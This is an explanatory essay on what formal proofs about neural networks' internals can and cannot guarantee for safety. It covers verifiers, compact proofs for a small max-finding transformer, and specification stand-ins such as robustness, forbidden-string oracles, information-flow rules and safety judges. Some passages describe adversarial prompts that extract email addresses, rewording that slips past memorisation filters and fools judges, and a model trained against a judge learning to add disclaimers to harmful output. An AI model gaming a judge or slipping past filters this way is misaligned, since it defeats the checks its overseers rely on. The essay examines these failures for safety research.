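# The gap between what is proved about a neural network's internals and what safety requires

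## What a proof about a neural network says

A formal proof about a neural network shows mathematically that the network has an exactly stated property. Researchers have produced such proofs since the 2010s, mostly for small networks that classify images or control machines. More recently, some have begun to build proofs on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. Much of this work is intended to support safety, but a theorem covers one mathematical object, one property and one choice of inputs, while a safety claim concerns a running system and the people around it. Getting from the theorem to the safety claim requires further premises, most of which are not mathematical.

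### Networks, circuits and features

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple nonlinear step, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number that a layer produces is called a neuron. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a precisely defined function, like a polynomial, even if nobody can say in words what it computes.

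*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates this with two networks of the same shape, each with two inputs and three inner neurons. The first uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), but it is much less clear what it computes in general.

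Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Components called attention heads then move information between positions. For each token, a head computes proportions that add up to one and blends information from the tokens in those proportions. Between the attention steps, ordinary layers process each position separately. After many rounds, the model returns a score for every possible next token. The whole model is still a single function with fixed weights, though a very large one.

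Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that such an explanation is always relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples, a qualification that matters for proofs.

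A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers think carries out some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they usually hold everything outside it at constant values (called patching) and compare the circuit with the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a circuit may match the network on every sampled input but stop matching when one of those inputs changes very slightly.

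A feature is a direction or unit in the network's internal activity that researchers take to represent a concept. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that the autoencoder's middle layer has many more neurons than the layer it rewrites, and that the sum only approximates the original activity. A person or another model then labels each feature, usually by summarising the inputs that activate it.

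### Two forms of theorem

Most theorems about trained networks take one of two forms. A worst-case guarantee is a statement of the form

for every x in X, the property P holds of f(x),

where f is the network and X, the domain, is a set of inputs. The most common example is robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as the condition that every x within distance ε of a chosen input gives an output within distance δ of the original output. Properties can also come from the application. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one, and its Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict".

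An average-case guarantee has the form

the average of s(x, f(x)) over inputs x drawn from D is at least b,

where s is a score, D an input distribution and b a number. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem bounds the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this form, and prove such bounds for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. They describe two extremes of proof. An empty proof establishes a bound so low that it holds of any network, while a brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input and gets the exact average, at a cost that soon becomes impossible. Knowledge of the algorithm inside the network serves to find something in between.

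When D gives every input in a finite domain nonzero probability, an average accuracy of exactly 1 is equivalent to a worst-case guarantee. Any lower accuracy allows failures, and the theorem does not show which inputs they would occur on.

### Verifiers, and why testing is not enough

A verifier is a program that tries to settle a worst-case statement and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two qualities by which researchers classify verifiers. A verifier is sound if it answers "true" only when the statement is true, and complete if it answers "true" whenever the statement is true. Safety requires soundness but not completeness, since an incomplete verifier only fails to prove some true statements.

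*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of incompleteness small enough to work by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be z = y₁ + y₂. Then z equals 2x₁ and never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic, a sound method that takes little compute, tracks only the range of each quantity. It bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and then z between −4 and 4, because it does not track that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. If the property to verify is z ≤ 3, the method can only return "unknown", even though the property is true.

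Complete verifiers get round this by splitting the problem into pieces, a technique called branch-and-bound. Cutting the ranges of x₁ and x₂ in half gives four smaller squares. The same arithmetic on these squares gives upper bounds of 3, 3, 1 and 1, which proves the property. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a complete verifier can still time out without an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers gave α,β-CROWN, the program that won the competition, 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers, and that it left 2,994 unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

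Whether a verifier is complete affects how to read its results. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved worst-case statements about which token gets the most weight from an attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Previous work had labeled two heads as detectors of repeated names. Over a small region around each of 60 prompts, they could certify the top token every time for the first head but only once for the second. Their method is sound but incomplete, meaning it can fail to certify a true statement, so the 59 remaining cases are unknown and do not prove that the second head is unstable. The heads already differed somewhat on the unperturbed prompts, where the first showed the expected pattern 60 times and the second 36 times, but certification widened the difference a great deal.

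A verifier can give wrong results even when its method is sound on paper. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, eight of 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample, according to Ladner and colleagues. The winner had one such result, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early work in progress, had 955. Ordinary benchmarks expose such errors only if somebody finds a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. These exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

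The planted counterexamples also show why testing cannot replace a worst-case proof, since a strong search missed a failure that was there. Szász and colleagues note that a search which answers "true" when it finds nothing is complete but unsound. Bollig's second network is a simpler example. Its three published outputs are all within 2% of the larger input, so a tester might well conclude that it computes a rough maximum. But for the inputs (−5, −3), its weights give an output of 0.07, when the larger input is −3.

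Testing also does not establish an average-case guarantee, because the average over a sample only estimates the average over the input distribution D. Statistics can bound the error, but the bound has some probability of being wrong, and it applies only if the sample came from D. The exception is a domain small enough to test completely, where testing is a brute-force proof.

### Five choices in every theorem

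Stating a theorem in either form requires choosing five things: the object it is about, the property, the inputs, the quantifier (every input, or an average), and the part of the output the property refers to. If any one of these is chosen poorly, the safety claim can be false even though the theorem is true.

Consider a tank with a thermometer at each end. The readings x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and the tank is too hot when either exceeds 0.8. A small classifier has three neurons:

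h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 0.8)

The classifier returns an alarm score, h₁ + h₂, and a normal score, 0.8 + 5h₃. The alarm sounds if the alarm score is higher. Since h₁ + h₂ always equals the larger of the two readings, the classifier is right whenever h₃ is zero.

| Readings (x₁, x₂) | Alarm score | Normal score | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.8 | normal | yes |
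| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.8 | alarm | yes |
| (0.1, 0.85) | 0.85 | 0.8 | alarm | yes |
| (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1.3 | normal | no |

The mistakes fill a thin triangle in one corner of the square of possible readings that covers 1.6% of the square's area. A hundred test readings drawn uniformly at random from the square will all miss the triangle about one time in five. The fault is still serious, because if the wire to the first thermometer breaks and x₁ drops to 0, the alarm never sounds, however hot the other end gets.

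The safety claim is that the alarm sounds whenever the tank is too hot. The theorem that would support this claim is that the classifier outputs "alarm" for every pair of readings in which either is above 0.8. The last row of the table shows that this theorem is false. Each of the statements below changes one choice in it and is true.

- The inputs: for every too-hot pair of readings that differ by at most 0.5, the label is "alarm". The two ends of a tank usually have similar temperatures, so the restriction looks harmless. A broken wire takes the readings outside it.
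- The quantifier: over too-hot readings drawn evenly, the label is "alarm" at least 95% of the time. The exact figure is about 95.6%, and all of the failures lie in the one corner to which a broken wire leads.
- The part of the output: for every too-hot pair of readings, the alarm score is above 0.8. This is so even at (0, 0.9), but the label depends on the normal score as well.
- The property: for every too-hot pair of readings, raising x₁ never turns an "alarm" into a "normal". Any engineer would want this to hold. At (0, 0.9) there is no alarm to lose.
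- The object: with h₃ held at zero, the label is "alarm" for every too-hot pair of readings. This is a theorem about a circuit made of h₁ and h₂. Because h₃ is zero on 98% of the square, somebody working from typical readings could easily leave it out of the circuit, but the classifier that runs still contains it.

None of these theorems contains an error, and a better verifier would not help with any of them.

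### From theorem to safety claim

If somebody now deletes h₃ from the classifier itself, the full theorem becomes true of the network in use, and a sound verifier can confirm it. The theorem still doesn't establish whether 0.8 is the right threshold, or whether a hot spot could form in the middle of the tank, away from both thermometers. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification, the formal property that stands in for what people want, and "validation" for checking that the specification is the right one. A proof can settle the first question, but answering the second requires knowledge of tanks.

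Validation is harder for neural networks than for most software, because people tend to use networks where they cannot write down the right answer. Bollig observes that if there were a formula for when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need the network. People can usually specify only part of what they want. For example, a network that advised "strong left" in every situation would satisfy Property 3 of ACAS Xu but would be unsafe to fly with.

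To get from a theorem to the claim that a deployed system is safe, then, one needs a chain of premises:

1. The verified object has the stated property, over the whole domain or on average over the input distribution.
2. The property is an adequate stand-in for safe behaviour. If it mentions learned features, those features track the concepts in their labels.
3. The deployment inputs, those the system actually receives in use, lie in the domain or follow the distribution.
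4. The program that runs computes the same thing as the verified object, in spite of differences such as the rounding of numbers.
5. When the network's outputs have the property, the larger system of machines and people around it stays safe.

Only the first of these is a theorem. The weaknesses in the rest also affect ordinary network verification, not just proofs about circuits and features. Cordeiro and colleagues find that the inputs a network will receive in operation are usually not precisely defined, that verifiers work on a translated copy of the trained network, and that tools for connecting a verified network to the specification of the system around it are still at an early stage.

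## Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

In June 2024, Gross and colleagues published the first proofs of a transformer's performance that rest on a mechanistic interpretation. The model is small enough that a reader can follow the argument from its weights to the theorem.

### The task and the algorithm

The model receives a list of four integers from 0 to 63, such as 12, 30, 50, 7, and has to return the largest. It is a transformer whose one layer contains only a single attention head. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, or less than 2.5% of all possible lists. The models' average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%.

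To learn how the models find the largest number, the researchers split the calculation into three paths. The first determines how much the last position attends to each number in the list. The second determines how attending to a number changes the output scores. The third, the direct path, runs from the last number to the output without passing through the attention head.

The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by a factor of about 3.4. Attention to a number then mostly raises that number's own output score. The direct path and the order of the list contribute very little. The model therefore finds the largest number by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever gets the attention. For example, in the list 12, 49, 50, 7, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all of the rest,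 so the output score for 50 rises the most.

This description is approximate. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, because such a number often raises some other output score more than its own. The neglected paths also have small effects. A proof has to account for both.

### From the algorithm to a bound

The theorem fits the template for an average-case guarantee. The score s is 1 if the model assigns its highest output value to the largest number in the list and 0 otherwise, so the bound b is a lower bound on accuracy. D is the uniform distribution over the 64⁴ lists. The template also allows any other score or distribution that can be defined.

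Each proof consists of a program that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and a pen-and-paper argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof that its accuracy is at least the number returned.

A brute-force program tries every list, but the interpretation makes it possible to try far fewer. In what Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof (the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible integers), the program only considers lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Take the list 12, 30, 50, 7 again. The attention head outputs a weighted average, and its effect on the answer is most extreme when the places other than the largest and last, here those of 12 and 30, all hold the same number. So if the model is right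 on 12, 12, 50, 7 and on 30, 30, 50, 7, it must also be right on the original list. This leaves fewer than 180,000 cases to check.

The proof must also account for the parts of the model treated as unimportant in the interpretation, because the theorem covers the whole model. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero in an ordinary patching test, mean accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This shows that position hardly matters overall, but it could still change the answer on a particular list. In the proofs, they therefore give each unexplained part the most damaging values possible within limits calculated from the weights, and count a case as correct only if the answer is still right. They call this pessimal ablation.

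The assumed damage can exceed what any real list would cause. For instance, the cubic proof calculates the effect of position on the output as if all the attention went to the worst position, even though the same calculation spreads attention over the list. Some lists that the model gets right therefore fail the check.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (mean of 151 models) | Arithmetic operations | Lists without a guarantee |
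|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 140 trillion | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 34 million | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2 million | 5 million |

The sub-cubic proof needs less computation because it takes the worst case of several parts separately and adds the results, even where no single list could produce all of those worst cases at once. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way. The size of the loss depends on how the proof handles each term. Gross and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 0.702 by moving the average of one term into another before taking the worst case. Without that step, the bound is 0.349. Another variant, which approximates the direct path and bounds the remainder crudely, guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of 16.8 million lists. These bounds all apply to the same models, so a low bound may reflect a loose proof rather than a bad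 model.

The losses also compound, because the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers approximated each table separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. One option they raise is to settle for estimates of typical behaviour, the approach of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work.

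### Reading the theorem literally

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. A bound of 0.9531 guarantees that the model is right on about 15,990,000 of them and leaves about 787,000 without a guarantee. Brute force shows that an average model gets about 13,000 lists wrong, so most of the 787,000 are right answers that the cubic proof could not confirm. But the theorem alone doesn't identify any of the 787,000 lists or show which ones the model gets wrong.

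This matters if the errors are concentrated in particular kinds of lists. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to 6, and 2,401 lists contain only those numbers. The theorem would still be true if the model got every one of these lists wrong, so it offers no assurance to somebody who wants to use the model only on small numbers.

The calculation behind the cubic proof contains more information than the theorem. The program groups lists by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the remaining places hold a number smaller than the largest. Within each group, it finds which smaller numbers pass the check, then counts the lists made up of those numbers. Keeping the lists as well as the count would give a worst-case guarantee that the model returns the largest number for every list in a set of about 16 million that anyone could look up. Gross and colleagues use only the total because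 their theorem is about accuracy.

The theorem also includes nothing about attention or copying. The proof uses them to save work, but the conclusion is only about outputs, so a model that found the largest number in an entirely different way could satisfy the same theorem. A proof can therefore use a network's internals without establishing a property of them.

For lists of four numbers, the proof isn't needed to confirm the model's accuracy, since checking every list takes about a minute and a half. It is more useful for longer lists. For 20 numbers, brute force would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, the 2020 language model, while the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 0.884. That guarantee still allows errors on up to 11.6% of lists, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ of them. Sampling gives an estimated accuracy of around 0.995 but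 doesn't guarantee it.

### What was easy about this task

Almost all of the difficulty here lay in proving the theorem, because the task met three conditions that don't hold for a chatbot. First, a formula gives the right answer, so the score measures exactly what people want from the model. Second, the inputs are a finite set that a computer can list. Third, the uniform distribution is the true input distribution by definition, because Gross and colleagues trained the models on it and defined success by it, and the models have no users who might send other inputs.

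The paper's appendices explain what it would take to change the input distribution. The program checks groups of lists in one step and combines the results in another. Only the second step has to change, and it needs the probability of the lists in each group instead of a count. The bound may get worse, because the proof might use little computation on the groups that are now most probable. Even an infinite set of inputs is possible in principle. Brute force then becomes an integral, which a computer can evaluate if it can calculate the probability density and the input space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

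Both extensions require a distribution that somebody can write down. That is easy for lists of integers, but nobody has a formula for the probability of each message that people will send to a language model. The template also requires a correct answer for each input, or at least a rule for scoring the output. If the deployment distribution is unknown, one suggestion in the appendices is to prove a bound over a very broad distribution that covers the possibilities, but a model can have a high average over a broad distribution and still do poorly on a narrow part of it.

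In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan (2025) raised a related objection with Gross, the lead author: overall accuracy seems to be the wrong quantity to bound if the worry is a small chance of something very bad. Gross replied that the same strategy can give some inputs much more weight, or aim to show that no bad input exists, but added, "You just might get much worse bounds."

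### Using proofs to test explanations

Gross also told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way of measuring how good an explanation is, because proofs are very hard to get. If an explanation captures what a network does, it should allow a short proof with a tight bound. If it misses something important, the proof must assume the worst about the missing part, which should ruin the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for interpretability, classes such proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers found by other methods.

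*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs in this way to compare rival explanations. The networks it studied learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to return the one equivalent to performing both in turn. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that networks trained on such tasks represent the rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues later argued that each neuron instead sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and responds almost identically to all members of a class. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which the neurons' weights come from small symmetric sets of points that the rearrangements permute.

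They turned an explanation into a bound as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer is sure to beat all the others.
3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

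For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network, and the difference between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A wrong explanation can produce a weak bound but not a false theorem, because step 3 measures the real network against the explanation.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force showed that their mean accuracy was 100%, but the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% for every network. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time that brute force took, but it still gave 0% for roughly half. When the researchers investigated these failures, they found a gap in their understanding that the networks' perfect accuracy could not reveal. Many of the networks did not fit the explanation. For instance, some lacked neurons that it required.

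However, a poor bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for one. Wu and colleagues point out that the coset explanation makes correct observations about individual neurons, and that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they translated it into a proof. No mechanical procedure turns an informal explanation into a formal one, so a poor bound may be due to the translation rather than the explanation. A tight bound is less ambiguous, since only an explanation close to the real network could have produced it with so little computation.

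None of this has any bearing on safety. Brute force takes about two seconds on these networks, so their accuracy was never in doubt, and no one relies on them to combine rearrangements correctly. The researchers learned from the proofs which explanation was more complete. A proof can be valuable for comparing explanations even when its theorem is of no practical interest, but completing one is not in itself progress towards a safety guarantee.

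Later work has extended the method to other components, but as of August 2026, proofs of this kind were still limited to small models, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026). *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) derives useful bounds for a layer of ordinary neurons, which the Max-of-4 models lack, in a network that does clock-style addition. Researchers also had to write each proof strategy by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. When tested on a small language model that writes simple stories, this approach gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the errors were too large for any meaningful bound on the whole model.

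## Turning safe behaviour into a formula

For the transformers that find the largest number in a list, the specification is that the output should equal the maximum of the inputs. Nobody has a comparable specification for a safe chatbot. Researchers who want to prove something about a language model therefore choose a narrower property to stand in for safety, and the proof's value for safety depends largely on that choice.

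### What a specification must contain

A specification needs a precondition, which defines the inputs it applies to, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs. The standard language for writing both, VNN-LIB, is quite limited, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. For example, it can't refer to the neurons inside a network, so it can't express properties of learned features.

In any specification language, the postcondition has to give a definite answer for every possible output. For language models, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calls this part an oracle, a deterministic procedure that takes a complete response and returns yes or no. "The response contains this email address" can serve as an oracle, but "the response is harmful" can't until somebody supplies a procedure for deciding whether a response is harmful.

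People make mistakes in formal statements even when every term is mathematical. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written for the proof checker Lean, defines a misformalisation as a formal statement that doesn't faithfully capture the intended one. Problem 978 of the mathematician Paul Erdős needed several extra conditions after repeated attempts to formalise it, because informal mathematics often leaves out trivial cases without saying so. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for another of his problems, number 728. Lean could confirm the proof but not that it solved the version Erdős intended, which was unclear at first because the published problem was vague (*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, 2026).

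### Why "harmful" and "honest" resist definition

Whether a response is harmful depends on its context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that a request about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but not elsewhere, and that accurate journalism has to describe violence that a general-purpose chatbot might have to avoid. A formula whose only input is the text gives the same result in every country and for every purpose.

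Whether a reply is harmful also depends on facts outside the text. "Yes, take two more tablets" is good advice for one patient and could kill another. A formula that distinguishes the two cases would need to include facts about the patient and a model of what the drug does.

Whether a statement is honest also depends on what the speaker believes and intends. A person can honestly say something false if they believe it, or deceive by choosing a true statement that gives a false impression. A formula for honesty would have to define what a model believes and intends, which is one reason to look for specifications in terms of its internal features. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about some cases, such as when a persuasive political message becomes manipulation.

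### The dilemma of a complete formula

Bollig's remark about pictures of dogs illustrates a general dilemma, because a formula complete enough to verify a network would often be able to perform the same task as the network.

The dilemma doesn't arise when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are factors of a third, but it doesn't help find them. A factoring program can therefore have a complete specification and still be useful. By contrast, checking whether a picture shows a dog or whether medical advice is good takes much the same knowledge as producing the right answer.

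To get round this, researchers in formal methods have proposed specifying the larger system instead of the network. In a car with automatic emergency braking, for example, a network has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. But engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object, then work out which of the network's errors would break that requirement. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may not matter if the car brakes for both. The approach needs a formal model of the car, the road and the people on it, which is hard to write. It also needs a clear physical requirement, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a minimum distance.

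Where this isn't possible, researchers use one of several substitutes.

### Local robustness

Robustness to changes smaller than some size ε can be defined without defining a dog, by assuming that changes this small never turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. A network can be robust in this sense even if its original answer was wrong.

The assumption can fail. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines a handwritten-digit classifier that was proved to label 87% of test images correctly and keep the same label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered images by hand, within this limit, so that people would see a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. The theorem was still true, but it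 guaranteed the same answer for images where the answer should have changed.

A smaller ε would avoid this problem, but the theorem would then leave out larger changes that are harmless. An ideal measure of distance would always place two pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could classify a picture by finding the nearest labelled example. Defining a small change therefore raises the same dilemma as writing a complete formula.

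### Agreement with a reference program

Another substitute is a short program that people can read. The theorem shows that the network, or a circuit within it, gives the same answer as the program for every input in the domain. It guarantees nothing about behaviour that the program doesn't cover, and any mistake in the program becomes part of the specification.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved a theorem of this kind for a circuit in a modified model the size of GPT-2. The circuit's task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double, and it agrees with the reference program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Such a specification could fail if the reference program were wrong. For example, a program that counted every apostrophe as an opening quotation mark would wrongly require a closing mark after "the '90s", and a network could pass verification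 only by making the same mistake.

Somani's theorem also uses projection, which means that it compares only a few candidate outputs. If T is the set of candidates, the projected decision is

d(x) = the token in T to which the model gives the highest score.

Here T contains only the two quotation marks, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Suppose the model scores the single mark 3, the double mark 2 and the word "the" 7. The projected decision is the single mark, as the specification requires, but the most likely next token is "the".

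Projection is reasonable for studying how a circuit tells two options apart, and it makes the proof much easier. Somani doesn't claim anything about the full vocabulary. To conclude anything about what the model will write, one would also have to prove that some token in T scores higher than every token outside it. This matters for safety because a proof that "Sorry" always scores higher than "Sure" after a dangerous request doesn't rule out a compliant reply that starts with another word.

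### Forbidden strings and actions

The next substitute is a list of things that must not appear in the output. Language models usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute, so a single prompt can lead to a vast number of responses. BEAVER bounds the total probability of those that satisfy an oracle:

1. Start a tree of partial responses to the prompt.
2. Take the most probable response that the search hasn't settled yet.
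3. If it is incomplete, run the model once and add every possible next token. If it is complete, apply the oracle.
4. Add up the probabilities of the responses that satisfy the oracle, those that violate it, and those still unsettled.

Suppose these totals are 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18. The probability of a satisfactory response is then at least 0.70 and at most 0.88. The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops, and more searching narrows them.

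Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. In their privacy test, a response violated the property if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the energy company Enron's archive. They called a prompt risky if it had more than a 10% chance of producing a violation. They sampled prompts that combined a request with adversarial instructions, and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts were risky for every model.

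These results cover only leaks of exact addresses within the first 16 tokens of a response. A response that spells out an address as "jane dot doe at enron dot com" satisfies the oracle, as does one that gives the address after the 16th token. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) found a similar weakness in a filter that blocks all word-for-word copying of training text. Prompts that asked for the text in a slightly different style could still extract it. Rules about actions can fail in the same way. For example, an agent forbidden to delete a file might overwrite it with an empty one.

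Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as harmfulness have "no complete formal specification" and that their guarantees are relative to the chosen oracle.

### Information-flow rules

For AI agents, which use tools such as email and file systems, a specification can restrict where data goes instead of what the output contains. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. A program around the model stops secret data from reaching public destinations and untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions. Because this program enforces the rules whatever the model outputs, the proof doesn't have to analyse the model's weights.

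The strongest property of this kind is noninterference. If s and s′ are any two values of the secret data and p is the public data, it requires

public output of (s, p) = public output of (s′, p).

An outsider then learns nothing about the secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this too restrictive in practice, because it would essentially stop an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. The paper instead proves a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct copying of secret data but not leaks through the agent's decisions. For example, an assistant might read a patient's test results and book an appointment at a cancer clinic only if they are positive. No text from the test results reaches the booking system, but anyone who sees the booking can guess the result.

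Proofs of noninterference exist for some agent systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes machine-checked ones, which hold within a formal model of the system. If that model left out how long the agent takes to reply, for example, the theorem wouldn't cover leaks through timing.

Information-flow rules also make a system less useful, because labels accumulate as data moves through it until the rules block much of its useful work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness was strongly associated with how the agents and tools were connected, so better design can reduce it. The other remedy is to remove labels from data that is safe to release, but somebody has to decide what is safe. Similarly, *SPA* (2026) notes that more flexible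 policies make the guarantee depend on whether people have written a correct and complete policy for each tool.

### A judge model as the specification

The most flexible substitute is a judge, a second model that classifies a response as safe or unsafe. BEAVER can use any deterministic judge as an oracle. Its toxicity test already uses a learned classifier and counts a response as a violation if it scores 0.5 or more.

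Such a theorem is about the judge's labels. Its relation to actual harm is

P(harmful) ≤ P(judge flags the response) + P(harmful, but judge passes it).

The proof can bound the first term on the right. The second is the judge's rate of missed harm, and estimating it requires people to label responses.

Several studies suggest that it can be large. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites experiments in which small changes to the wording made judges pass up to 100% of harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with thousands of human labels on responses to adversarial attacks, and found that they did little better than chance on average. This result may not hold for ordinary conversations, because people only labelled responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Using several judges didn't reliably fix the problem, since they sometimes agreed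 almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

A judge may also apply a different definition of safety from the one in its instructions. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges modified definitions, such as one in which any mention of sexual content is unsafe but any mention of self-harm is safe. On one dataset, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. They did about equally well on the standard definition whether or not it was in their instructions. A theorem that used one of these judges would therefore be partly about an unwritten notion of safety from the judge's training.

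The judges were more than twice as responsive when Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort the same texts into categories 1 and 2. This may be a useful way to build a better oracle, but the researchers warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with false information.

### Optimising a model against the stand-in

Every formula used as a stand-in for safe behaviour misclassifies some outputs. If developers train the model to satisfy the formula, those outputs can become more common.

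Suppose a judge flags every openly harmful response but passes harmful responses that include a polite disclaimer. Developers train a model until the judge no longer flags anything. A third of the responses it used to flag become harmless, and the rest stay harmful but gain a disclaimer.

| Per 1,000 responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 900 | 930 |
| Openly harmful | 90 | 0 |
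| Harmful with a disclaimer | 10 | 70 |
| Flagged by the judge | 90 | 0 |
| Actually harmful | 100 | 70 |

The model is now somewhat safer, but the judge misses 70 harmful responses instead of 10. Training did not favour harmless responses over harmful ones with disclaimers, because the judge passes both. A verifier could prove that the judge passes every response, even though 7% of them are harmful. The judge's error rate before training would not predict its error rate afterwards.

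Selecting outputs can have the same effect as training. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that generates many responses and keeps the one a judge considers most harmful. In one comparison, this attack looked the most successful but was the least successful after correction for the judge's false alarms. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar pattern in digit classifiers. The more robust a classifier was, the more often it disagreed with people about images the researchers had altered.

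Somani ran into this problem after replacing some attention heads in a small transformer with readable programs and retraining it to restore its performance. The answers became correct again, but the model had learned to bypass the programs, because the training score measured only the answers and not whether the programs produced them. In the larger model, Somani therefore trained only the parameters that have no effect when the program is removed, so that training could not create a new bypass. People can use this kind of constraint when they know exactly which route to block. For a property like harmlessness, a more realistic precaution is to keep the specification out of training and have people label a fresh sample of the responses that satisfy it.

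### Yes-or-no and graded properties

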